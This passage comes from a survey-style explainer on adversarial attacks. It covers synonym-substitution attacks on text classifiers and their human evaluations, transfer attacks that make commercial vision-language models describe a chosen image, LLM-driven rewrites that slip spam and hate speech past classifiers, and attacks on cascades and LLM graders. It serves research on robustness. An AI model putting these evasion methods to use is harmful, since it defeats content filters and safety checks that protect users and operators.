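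Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. People rated pairs of words and pairs of passages at different similarity levels, and the researchers set the thresholds where the average answer was "agree". This raised the minimum similarity between words to 0.9. They give TextFooler's own limit as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues had described it as 0.7. The minimum similarity between passages became 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and LanguageTool had to find no new errors. The search procedure stayed the same:

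| Test set | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

Workers now identified altered film reviews with 58.8% accuracy, closer to chance. The word-similarity threshold accounted for most of the fall in the attack's success. Without it, the success rate on IMDB reviews rose back to 87.1%. The rate was 45.0% without the passage threshold and 15.0% without the grammar check.

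The experiment also showed that TextFooler's reported success rate had been higher than the genetic search's because TextFooler used more permissive filters. With identical filters, the genetic search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose filters and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, though it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

The rates after filtering don't directly count valid attacks, because a threshold set by average ratings discards some good replacements with lower similarity and admits some bad ones with higher similarity. Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter attack often produced verbs in the wrong form and that LanguageTool missed these errors.

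### From single words to whole attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, reached a harsher verdict. They ran four attacks on BERT, using AG's News and Yelp reviews, and had crowdworkers judge 100 replacements from each attack inside an 11-word stretch of text. Five people rated each replacement on a seven-point scale, again for whether it preserved the meaning:

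| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Replacements rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

The 13% for PWWS is even lower than Chiang and Lee's count from the dictionary. The instructions may have made these workers strict. In a trial run, many had accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable, so Hauser and colleagues added a note that fitting the same context isn't enough.

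An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement is. They estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ p(1)·q + p(2)·q² + p(3)·q³ + …

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With TextFooler's q of 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. The total came to about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. This is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

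The formula assumes that the quality of each replacement is independent of the others. Hauser and colleagues admit that this is false but expect the error to make their estimate of valid attacks too high, partly because readers who see several changes are less likely to accept the whole text. The estimate could also be too low, because some texts may have good synonyms for most of their words while others have almost none. In the extreme case, where each attack contains only good or only bad replacements, roughly a quarter of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The 4% estimate is therefore much less certain than the ratings of individual words.

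Hauser and colleagues report that TextFooler's sentence filter compares each new version of a text with the previous version. When they compared every version with the original instead and kept the same threshold, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 7.5% and 11.1%. These thresholds are looser than those Morris and colleagues chose, but the success rates are similarly low.

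### Readers who see only the altered text

Ratings of meaning do not show which label people would choose. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran the largest study of this question, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 participants, nine word-level attacks and more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. They counted far fewer human evaluators for earlier attacks: two for TextFooler, three each for BERT-Attack and BAE, six for PWWS and 20 for the genetic search.

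Participants first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, never two versions of the same one. They labelled each as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered reviews beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived. Some of the results were:

| Text | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
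|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Genetic search (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers found BAE's replacements, which BERT generated to fit the sentence, less suspicious than TextFooler's, but they picked the correct label for BAE's altered reviews barely more often than chance. TextFooler's reviews often looked tampered with, but readers labelled them almost as accurately as the originals.

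Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of adversarial examples in a different class. But participants also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points. The suspicion figures may overstate what ordinary readers would notice, because participants had been told to expect computer-altered texts and half the texts in the first part of the questionnaire were altered. The sample also gave light and heavy alterations equal weight where possible, and heavily altered reviews aroused more suspicion. Even so, participants who knew how many words had changed correctly identified 52% of the changed words.

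The grammar results are harder to trust. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that grammatical errors did not make a text more suspicious, and that people found fewer errors in more heavily altered reviews. But the question was whether the text followed grammar rules, so "yes" meant it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, both findings would reverse. The published table doesn't show which way the researchers interpreted the answers.

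In other tests of TextFooler, judges also often gave the altered text the same label as the original. Jin and colleagues' judges did so for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. The 93% comes from a study of IMDB reviews by Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They counted average sentiment ratings below 3 on a five-point scale as negative and those above 3 as positive. They left out texts rated exactly 3, which may have removed some of the most damaged examples and raised the percentage.

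One of their examples shows how 93% and 4% can both describe the same attack. A reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The classifier switched to positive, but readers gave the altered review the lowest sentiment rating, presumably because the rest of it was still clearly negative. The substitution fails any test of whether the new word means the same as the old one, but the review as a whole is still negative, so the classifier is wrong.

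Changing words is more likely to change the correct label in tasks that depend on exact wording. *AdvExpander* reports a test in which the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. People labelled only 71.5% of TextFooler's examples correctly, mostly because TextFooler chose poor synonyms. A high attack success rate on long reviews is therefore better evidence of real model errors than the same rate on question pairs or entailment.

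Mozes and colleagues tested whether people could do better than the algorithms. They instructed 43 crowdworkers to alter 170 reviews one word at a time, preserving meaning and grammar, and showed them the classifier's response on screen. The workers changed the predicted label for 48.8% of the reviews, but other readers judged that only 58% of those kept their original sentiment. In an earlier exercise that let them ignore meaning and grammar, their success rate was 86%. The workers needed about 11 queries for a valid example, compared with 515 for TextFooler. The results show how hard it is to find a valid replacement, but not how often one exists, because nobody could try thousands of combinations by hand.

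### Text that language models write or judge

Language models can now write the altered sentence or replace the human judge. *Q-FAKER* (2025) describes an attack in which a language model generates the adversarial text. Four evaluators judged whether the text was still toxic, kept the original meaning and read as if a person had written it. The reported results favour the method on meaning and naturalness, but four evaluators are few compared with the 378 who exposed problems in earlier attacks. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), 31 master's and doctoral students took part in studies of automated peer review, one of which examined whether changes to the characters, words or sentences of research papers escape notice.

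*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to judge five word-level attacks that use only the target model's labels. On short film reviews, the attacks scored 61% to 66% for consistency with the original and 28% to 38% for fluency. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the unaltered reviews correctly. On AG's News, three of the attacks scored 76% to 82% for consistency but only 10% to 14% for fluency. Recent word-level attacks evidently still produce awkward text, at least by GPT-4o's ratings.

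Checking meaning with a model costs less than paying people to do it, but the model can also be attacked. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* describes attacks on similarity filters. These attacks swap words for antonyms while keeping the measured similarity as high as possible. An attack that tries many replacements against such a model may likewise end up with those the model gets wrong.

### Why text has no equivalent of a norm

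A program can check in a fraction of a second that no pixel has changed by more than 8 brightness levels, and for an ordinary photograph that usually means the label still applies. Counting replaced words is just as easy, but a low count doesn't show that the meaning is the same, since replacing one word turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable". Only someone who understands the sentence can judge whether it still means the same, and competent readers may disagree. In Morris and colleagues' survey, typically only about half of the ten judges chose the most popular of the five answers.

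Human checks are slow and expensive, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains, so researchers use substitutes such as sentence similarity scores. Li, Xu and colleagues set a minimum similarity of 0.84 for their attacks on AG's News. Such limits make comparisons fair, but the human studies give little reason to believe that most of the successful examples kept their meaning.

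*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark for several language tasks, used human annotators instead. Five people labelled each altered text, and the benchmark kept it only if at least four agreed on the original label. For most attacks on the sentiment task, this filter removed around 90% of the altered texts. In one entailment task, the attacks' average success rate after filtering was 3.9%. The filter can also remove texts that were already ambiguous before the attack, so a rejection doesn't prove that the attack changed the meaning.

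### What an attacker has to preserve

Morris and colleagues concluded that models are "relatively robust" to synonym substitution when the altered text must keep the same meaning and correct grammar, but a real attacker may not need to meet either condition. Someone trying to get an insult past an abuse filter can accept bad grammar and a reader who suspects tampering, as long as the target still feels insulted. Morris and colleagues give the example of an illegally shared document, whose readers know that someone has altered it and don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case in video, a pirated boxing match.

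Dyrmishi and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from similar cases, because spam, phishing and fake news have to work on people after they get past the filter, and clumsy wording can give them away. They cite a fake news story that evaded a detector after an attack introduced names such as "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take seriously. A phishing message therefore needs to look natural, but an insult only needs to remain insulting. Neither has to keep its exact meaning, so a test that requires the same meaning can reject harmful attacks. A test that checks only the labels can accept messages that would fool nobody.

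Even under the strict filtering thresholds of Morris and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts. In one case, BERT correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films". These success rates are far below those the attacks' designers reported, but a spammer who can draft ten versions of a message may need only one to get through.

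## Transfer between models, and attacks on today's large models

A company that sells access to a model usually keeps its parameters secret, so an attacker can't compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD require. Many attackers instead compute the perturbation on a substitute model and count on it to transfer to the target. This method still works on recent commercial models. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used it to make Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 describe a picture they chose instead of the one they submitted, and succeeded in 64% of cases. The success rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 31%.

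### A substitute in place of the target

The substitute model's parameters are often public. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the substitute that the target also gets wrong. This rate varies widely with the pair of models, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

The linear model from the earlier worked example shows how closely two models have to agree. There, the worst change of one brightness level per input lowered a photograph's score by 5.9, from +2 to −3.9, and so changed its label. Suppose the attacker knows only a substitute with weights of the same size, whose signs match the target's for a share p of the inputs. Changes to the matching inputs lower the target's score and changes to the others raise it, so the score falls by

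5.9 × (2p − 1)

If p is 50%, the effects cancel and the perturbation is no better than random noise. The label changes once p exceeds about 67%. A larger budget makes up for a lower p, so 60% is enough when each input can change by two brightness levels.

Several substitutes at once can also make up for a poor match. Suppose each one matches the target on 60% of inputs, independently of the others, and the attacker moves every input in the direction that most of them favour:

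| Substitutes | Signs that match the target | Target's score after a change of one level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | +0.8 |
| 3 | 65% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 68% | −0.2 (wrong class) |

Real substitutes have often learned from similar images and share some of their mismatches, so the gain is usually smaller than this.

If the substitute model is a poor match for the target, a text attacker can compensate only by replacing more words. But attacks such as TextFooler search by querying the target directly, so a substitute matters most for text when queries are expensive, limited or likely to attract attention.

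People who want to protect their own images also depend on transfer, because they seldom know which model will process the images they publish. Shahgir and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs that resist automated solvers and photographs that resist face recognition.

### How a gradient passes through an image encoder

A vision-language model begins with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Training moves each picture's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest phrase.

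Each step from the pixels to this similarity score is differentiable. If v is the vector that the encoder computes from an image x, and s is the similarity that the attacker wants to raise, the chain rule gives

∇ₓs = Jᵀ ∇ᵥs

∇ᵥs is the direction in which the vector should move, and the matrix J gives the rate at which each entry of the vector changes with each pixel value. Multiplying ∇ᵥs by the transpose of J converts that direction into pixel changes. PGD then works as it does on an ordinary classifier.

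Models that answer in words add a language model after the encoder. In PaliGemma 2, an open model from Google, an encoder called SigLIP processes the picture. A further layer converts the result into the same form as the tokens of the user's question (words or pieces of words), and the language model processes both together. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, describes an attack through this whole chain. The picture showed a red traffic light and the question was "should I stop or go?" The attack used PGD to minimise

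−(z_go − z_stop)

where the two terms are the logits of "go" and "stop" as the next token. The answer changed within eight steps:

| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "stop" 3.7 times as likely |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "go" 66 times as likely |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | "go" 730 times as likely |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "go" 3,400 times as likely |

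Most of the shift came from the fall in "stop". When NVIDIA targeted "eject" instead, PaliGemma 2 answered "eject". A conventional traffic-light classifier with two labels could not output that word, and a developer may not have planned for it.

This was a white-box attack, in which NVIDIA had access to the complete model and knew the exact question. NVIDIA also confined the changes to a white square, to imitate a sticker, and found the result very brittle. The square would need pixel-perfect placement to work on a real object, unless the attacker optimised it over random shifts, rotations and changes of brightness.

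An attacker without access to the target can leave out the language model and work on encoders alone. The attacker picks a target image x_t that shows the desired content, then looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise (1/M) Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_t)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E₁ to E_M are the encoders of M substitutes, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The altered image still looks like the original scene to a person, but its vectors resemble those of the target image. The formula contains no question or caption, so the attacker needn't know what the user will ask.

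### Transfer to commercial models in 2025 and 2026

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which matches random crops of the image to the target instead of only the whole picture. Later attacks build on it. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on commercial models, all with a budget of 16 brightness levels:

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
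|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, March 2025 | GPT-4o: 95% | Gemini 2.0: 78% | Claude 3.5: 29% |
| SGHA-Attack, February 2026 | GPT-4o: 97% | Gemini 2.0: 89% | Claude 3.5: 67% |
| VISTA, October 2026 | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
| PRAFAttack with a learned start, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 31% | Gemini 4 Argon: 45% | Claude Opus 5.5: 64% |

The second row comes from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which uses its own measure of fooling. The third comes from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), and the last from Shahgir and colleagues. The lower rates in the last row don't prove that newer models resist better, because the attacks, images and definitions of success all differ. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also covers GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It says direct transfer is less effective against commercial models because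 these models differ more from the substitutes, and it combines several encoders with random variations of the input to strengthen the test.

In the October and November tests, each model described both the altered image and the target image, and a second language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy counted 0.3 or more as a success, and Shahgir and colleagues required 0.5. For a version of VISTA that also queries the target, raising the threshold had a large effect:

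| Minimum similarity | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

Human judgments supported the lenient threshold. Three annotators who did not see the scores judged that 77.7% of 300 responses matched the target, close to the automatic count of 79.3%. A response counted as a match can still resemble the target only loosely. M-Attack and VISTA had nearly the same success rate on GPT-5, but the model's descriptions included at least two of the target's three keywords for 63% of M-Attack's images and only 35% of VISTA's.

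VISTA differs from M-Attack mainly in how it distributes the perturbation across the image. It covers parts of the image with grey squares and asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, about each covered version to find which regions affect the answers most. After 121 queries per image, it concentrates the perturbation on those regions and optimises it on eight encoders. On GPT-5 this made no clear difference, since M-Attack succeeded on 96 of the 100 images and VISTA on 93. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded on 9 images and VISTA on 64. Testing with M-Attack alone would have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look robust, much as an attack suited to linear models once made PDF detectors look safe.

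Extra reasoning before the answer gave little protection. With extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the target for 60% of images instead of 64%. The rate was 81% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode. This may be because the language model reasons from vectors that the attack has already altered. The wording of the request also mattered little, as four ways of asking for a description changed the rates by at most three percentage points.

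Shahgir and colleagues used a much larger sample, 3,000 pairs of images. They built on an existing method, PRAFAttack, which optimises a random perturbation for 300 steps, by training a small network to supply a better starting perturbation. Over all the pairs, the learned start raised success from 26% to 31% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 38% to 45% on Gemini 4 Argon and from 60% to 64% on Claude Opus 5.5. It also saved time, since on six open models 50 steps from the learned start did slightly better than 300 from a random one.

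On the open models, PRAFAttack succeeded on an average of 61.6% of ImageNet pairs with three substitute encoders and 72.6% with five, but using five took about 16 times the computation. The gain was largest for InternVL3.5, at 14 points. The five encoders include one from its predecessor, InternVL3, so similarity between substitute and target probably helped. The larger set also contains a bigger CLIP encoder, so the number of substitutes wasn't the only change.

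An attack can also fit its substitutes too closely. When Shahgir and colleagues quadrupled the number of parameters in their network, it fit the substitutes better during training. But without further optimisation, its perturbations succeeded on only 50.8% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for the smaller network.

The choice of scoring model can change such results as much as the choice of attack. When Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Terra rate the same descriptions instead of Qwen3.8-27B, the average success rate on the open models rose from 72.6% to 82.4%. One older attack scored only 0.4% on the same ImageNet pairs, so accidental matches are rare. The success rates also leave out some errors, because a description that fits neither picture doesn't count as a success.

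### The budget behind the success rates

The attacks in the first table could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, twice the common limit of 8/255 for photographs. In the VISTA test, the root-mean-square change across the picture was about 8 levels, half of the 16 allowed.

Attacks transfer much less often when the budget is smaller. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 82% when the budget shrank to 8 levels, and to 26% at 4 levels. The same reductions lowered it from 78% to 46% and 11% on Gemini 2.0, and from 29% to 5% and 1% on Claude 3.5. Shahgir and colleagues found a steeper drop on open models, where the success rate of PRAFAttack with three encoders fell from 61.6% at 16 levels to 22.5% at 8.

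Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report results for smaller budgets on newer models, but their figures look doubtful. They give 82% and 26% for GPT-5, 46% and 11% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 4 levels. All five are identical to the previous year's M-Attack figures for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. A different attack on different models is unlikely to produce the same five numbers, so the new table may include older results.

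### Frontier models without a published test

As of November 2026, there appears to be no published transfer test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, xAI's Grok 4.7 or Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Results on other models from the same companies are a poor guide to how these would perform, since Anthropic's model was the hardest of the three to mislead in March 2025 and the easiest in November 2026.

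### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The user gives an instruction, such as to decide whether a message is spam, and the model answers in words. TextFooler and PWWS are hard to use on such a classifier because they measure small changes in its probabilities, and many commercial services return only the answer.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, had language models write the attacks instead. Their more elaborate method, Dynamic Deceptor, runs in a loop:

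1. One model explains why the target gave the text its label.
2. Another turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
3. A third rewrites the text.
4. A fourth rates how similar the new text is to the original.
5. If the target's label hasn't changed, or the similarity is too low, the loop starts again with this feedback, for up to eight rounds.

A cheaper method, Static Deceptor, leaves out the explanation and the tailored instructions, and tells the rewriting model only whether it succeeded. It cost about 1.5 cents per text on GPT-4o, compared with 7 cents for the full loop.

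The targets were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts that the target had classified correctly, and tried to pass them off as harmless. In most tests the same model served as attacker and target, but in one GPT-4o attacked Llama:

| Texts | GPT-4o on itself, dynamic | GPT-4o on itself, static | Llama on itself, dynamic | Llama on itself, static | GPT-4o on Llama, dynamic |
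|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 52% | 25% | 64% | 74% | 53% |
| Other spam | 47% | 44% | 61% | 75% | 48% |
| Hate speech | 97% | 92% | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| Toxic comments | 75% | 75% | 86% | 60% | 53% |
| False political claims | 65% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 61% |

An older method, PromptAttack, instructs a language model to add typos, swap in synonyms or paraphrase, regardless of why the target model chose its label. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts in any of these tasks, even after Sultana and colleagues removed its quality filters. Such fixed instructions evidently rarely fool GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, whereas rewrites based on feedback often do.

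Some of the success is due to a lenient similarity check. Llama gave high ratings to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message. When GPT-4o wrote and checked the rewrites instead, the success rate against Llama's classification of political claims fell from 100% to 61%. GPT-4o's success rates against the two targets were within five points of each other on every task except toxic comments. The high rates in the Llama columns are therefore probably due more to lenient checking than to a weaker classifier.

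Sultana and colleagues also admit that their rewrites often soften the text. Hateful messages became less aggressive, spam lost its links and phone numbers, and some false claims became fictional scenarios. A classifier that accepts a softened insult may be right, so these rates overstate real errors, as similar rates did for synonym attacks. Part of the problem is how classifiers treat slang. One toxicity detector gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence advising against using a slur. Attackers therefore have a reason to remove slang, which also removes much of the insult.

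The same problem makes the transfer results hard to interpret. Sultana and colleagues tested the successful texts on smaller classifiers not used in the attack. These classifiers also missed between 68% and 100% of the texts, including all the hate speech. Shared weaknesses could explain these rates, but the rewrites might also no longer contain hate speech, in which case every accurate classifier would label them harmless. This ambiguity hardly arises with images when the pixel changes are kept small.

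The rewrites do read naturally by one automatic measure. A common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as strings of odd words. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts, it missed at least 91% of the Dynamic Deceptor examples on every task.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a classifier that separates lies from truthful statements. Language models paraphrase a statement up to ten times to reverse the classifier's label, and receive its label and confidence after each attempt. People perform the same task for comparison. Both the models and the people must preserve the statement's meaning, which the spam and hate-speech rewrites often did not do.

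Even ordinary rewording can change a language model's answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) summarises studies in which models gave inconsistent or less accurate answers when questions were reworded without changing their factual meaning. Most of these studies chose paraphrases by fixed rules or for variety, so they measure how much accuracy varies with normal wording. An attacker who searches for the worst wording should find more errors.

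*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) uses "input sequence variations" to mean mainly injected commands and hidden triggers. One experiment also includes rewording, using an evolutionary search that mixes token changes and paraphrases to attack language models that grade other models' answers. The attack succeeded in up to 73.8% of attempts, with the highest rate against Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Up to 62.6% of successful attacks transferred between open models. Some of the attacks give the grader a direct order, so these figures don't measure the effect of rewording alone.

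Maloyan also replaced the single grader with a committee of seven models from different families, which lowered the attacks' success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. The majority vote helped because not every attack transferred to every model.

### Cascades that start with a small model

Some services save money with a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a decision module, often another small language model, checks whether the answer is good enough. If it isn't, the question goes to a larger model. The FrugalGPT paper, which described an early cascade, reported savings of up to 98.3% compared with using one strong model for everything.

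A cascade also lets an attacker keep a question from reaching the larger model. In *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026), the attacker adds a suffix to the question and alternates between optimising one part of it to make the small model answer wrongly and another to make the decision module accept the answer. Without the second part, the module might reject the wrong answer and pass the question to the larger model, which could correct the error. To raise costs, an attacker can instead make the module reject good answers, so that easy questions go to the larger, more expensive model.

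Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades built from 12 model architectures on nine datasets. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 84.6%. When designed to raise costs, it increased token costs by up to 148.9% and running time by up to 108.9%. The attack adds a suffix that a reader would see, so the results provide little evidence about synonym substitution or paraphrase. But a paraphrase that misled both small components would also keep the question from reaching the large model.

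### Whether larger models resist better

A fair test of size would compare models with the same design and training data. The closest case in the image tests is Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested in two sizes:

| Attack | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39% | 53% |
| FOA-Attack | 42% | 57% |
| VISTA | 53% | 72% |

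The larger model was easier to mislead under all three attacks, perhaps partly because an attack succeeds only if the model recognisably describes the target image, and a more capable model does this better. An untargeted test, which would count any wrong description as a success, might give a different result.

Size doesn't predict robustness across model families either. In the ImageNet test with five encoders and a random start, PRAFAttack succeeded on 55% of pairs for Phi-4-reasoning-vision, with 15 billion parameters, and on 78% for Gemma 4, with 12 billion. It succeeded on 69% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 70% for Kimi-VL, a small open model. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more resistant, at 32%, but OpenAI has not published enough about it to tell whether this is due to its size, a different image encoder or its training method.

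For text, PromptAttack failed on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, whereas TextFooler fooled the older BERT on most film reviews. This difference may not reflect progress in the models, because the attacks weren't equally strong. TextFooler searched for the most damaging words, while PromptAttack followed fixed instructions. Maloyan found open graders more vulnerable than commercial ones, but the two groups differ in more than size.

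*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a more suitable design, testing four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 by replacing words with WordNet synonyms. But the largest of these models have only about 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiment picks the words at random, so the results can't show whether a frontier model would withstand an attacker who searches for the most damaging synonyms.

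## Why models have adversarial examples

Many adversarial examples work on several independently trained networks, so they can't all be accidents of one training run. Researchers have looked for the cause in how networks respond to their inputs, in the training data, and in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, but they have not agreed on one explanation.

### Near-linear response

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to near-linearity. If a network's scores respond almost linearly to thousands of inputs, tiny changes with the right signs add up to a large change in the scores. This fits the finding that a single gradient step often fools a model while random noise usually doesn't. If they are right, models whose weights mostly have the same signs should also share adversarial examples.

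Repeated small steps, however, were far better than one large step at reaching a chosen label on Inception v3. They would have no advantage if networks were fully linear. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, see this advantage as a sign that curvature matters too.

Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is not a sufficient explanation for adversarial examples. If all real photographs lay on a thin sheet within the space of possible images, a decision boundary that crossed the sheet at a right angle would be far from most of them. A boundary tilted until it was almost parallel to the sheet could separate the same photographs just as well, but a short step off the sheet would cross it. Both boundaries are linear, but only the tilted one is vulnerable to small changes. Linearity explains how small changes add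 up, but not why training produces weights that respond to patterns people don't notice.

### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace those weights to the data:

1. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Ordinary image collections contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse.
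3. Networks therefore come to rely on such patterns, and an attacker can change the label by reversing them.

Their definitions cover two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average of the worst case,

min y · f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ,

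is still positive. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

A classifier with only two measurements shows why training would favour a non-robust feature. Suppose a large measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint measurement, independent of the first, averages +0.1 and −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The faint one is more reliable, because its averages are two standard deviations from the midpoint instead of one. The most accurate classifier gives the large measurement a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 40. An attacker may then change each measurement by 0.2:

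| Measurements used | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.7% | 7.6% |
| Large one only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case with normally distributed data. They attribute the fragility to a mismatch between the distance used to limit the attacker and distance measured relative to the data's natural variation. The attacker can shift either measurement by the same amount, but a shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for the large measurement and four standard deviations for the faint one.

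To test whether real images contain such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each training image, picked a target class, and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class. They then stored the altered image with the target class as its label, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained only on these images, and the researchers tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

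| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because every dog in that training set might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would label the test dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The actual network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps identify unaltered cats.

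A companion experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until the last feature layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both images in the same way. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted images was considerably robust. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

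The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the dataset with fixed target classes, using perturbations made for a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this dataset were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

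In a published reply to the experiment, Goh pointed out that the perturbations might carry traces of visible features of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues report that he could get a small amount of accuracy from such traces when the targets were random. With fixed targets, visible features point to the wrong answer, so the traces are a less likely explanation. Goh also showed that the formal definition of useful, non-robust features includes artificial cases that combine a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues answer that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on the original test set.

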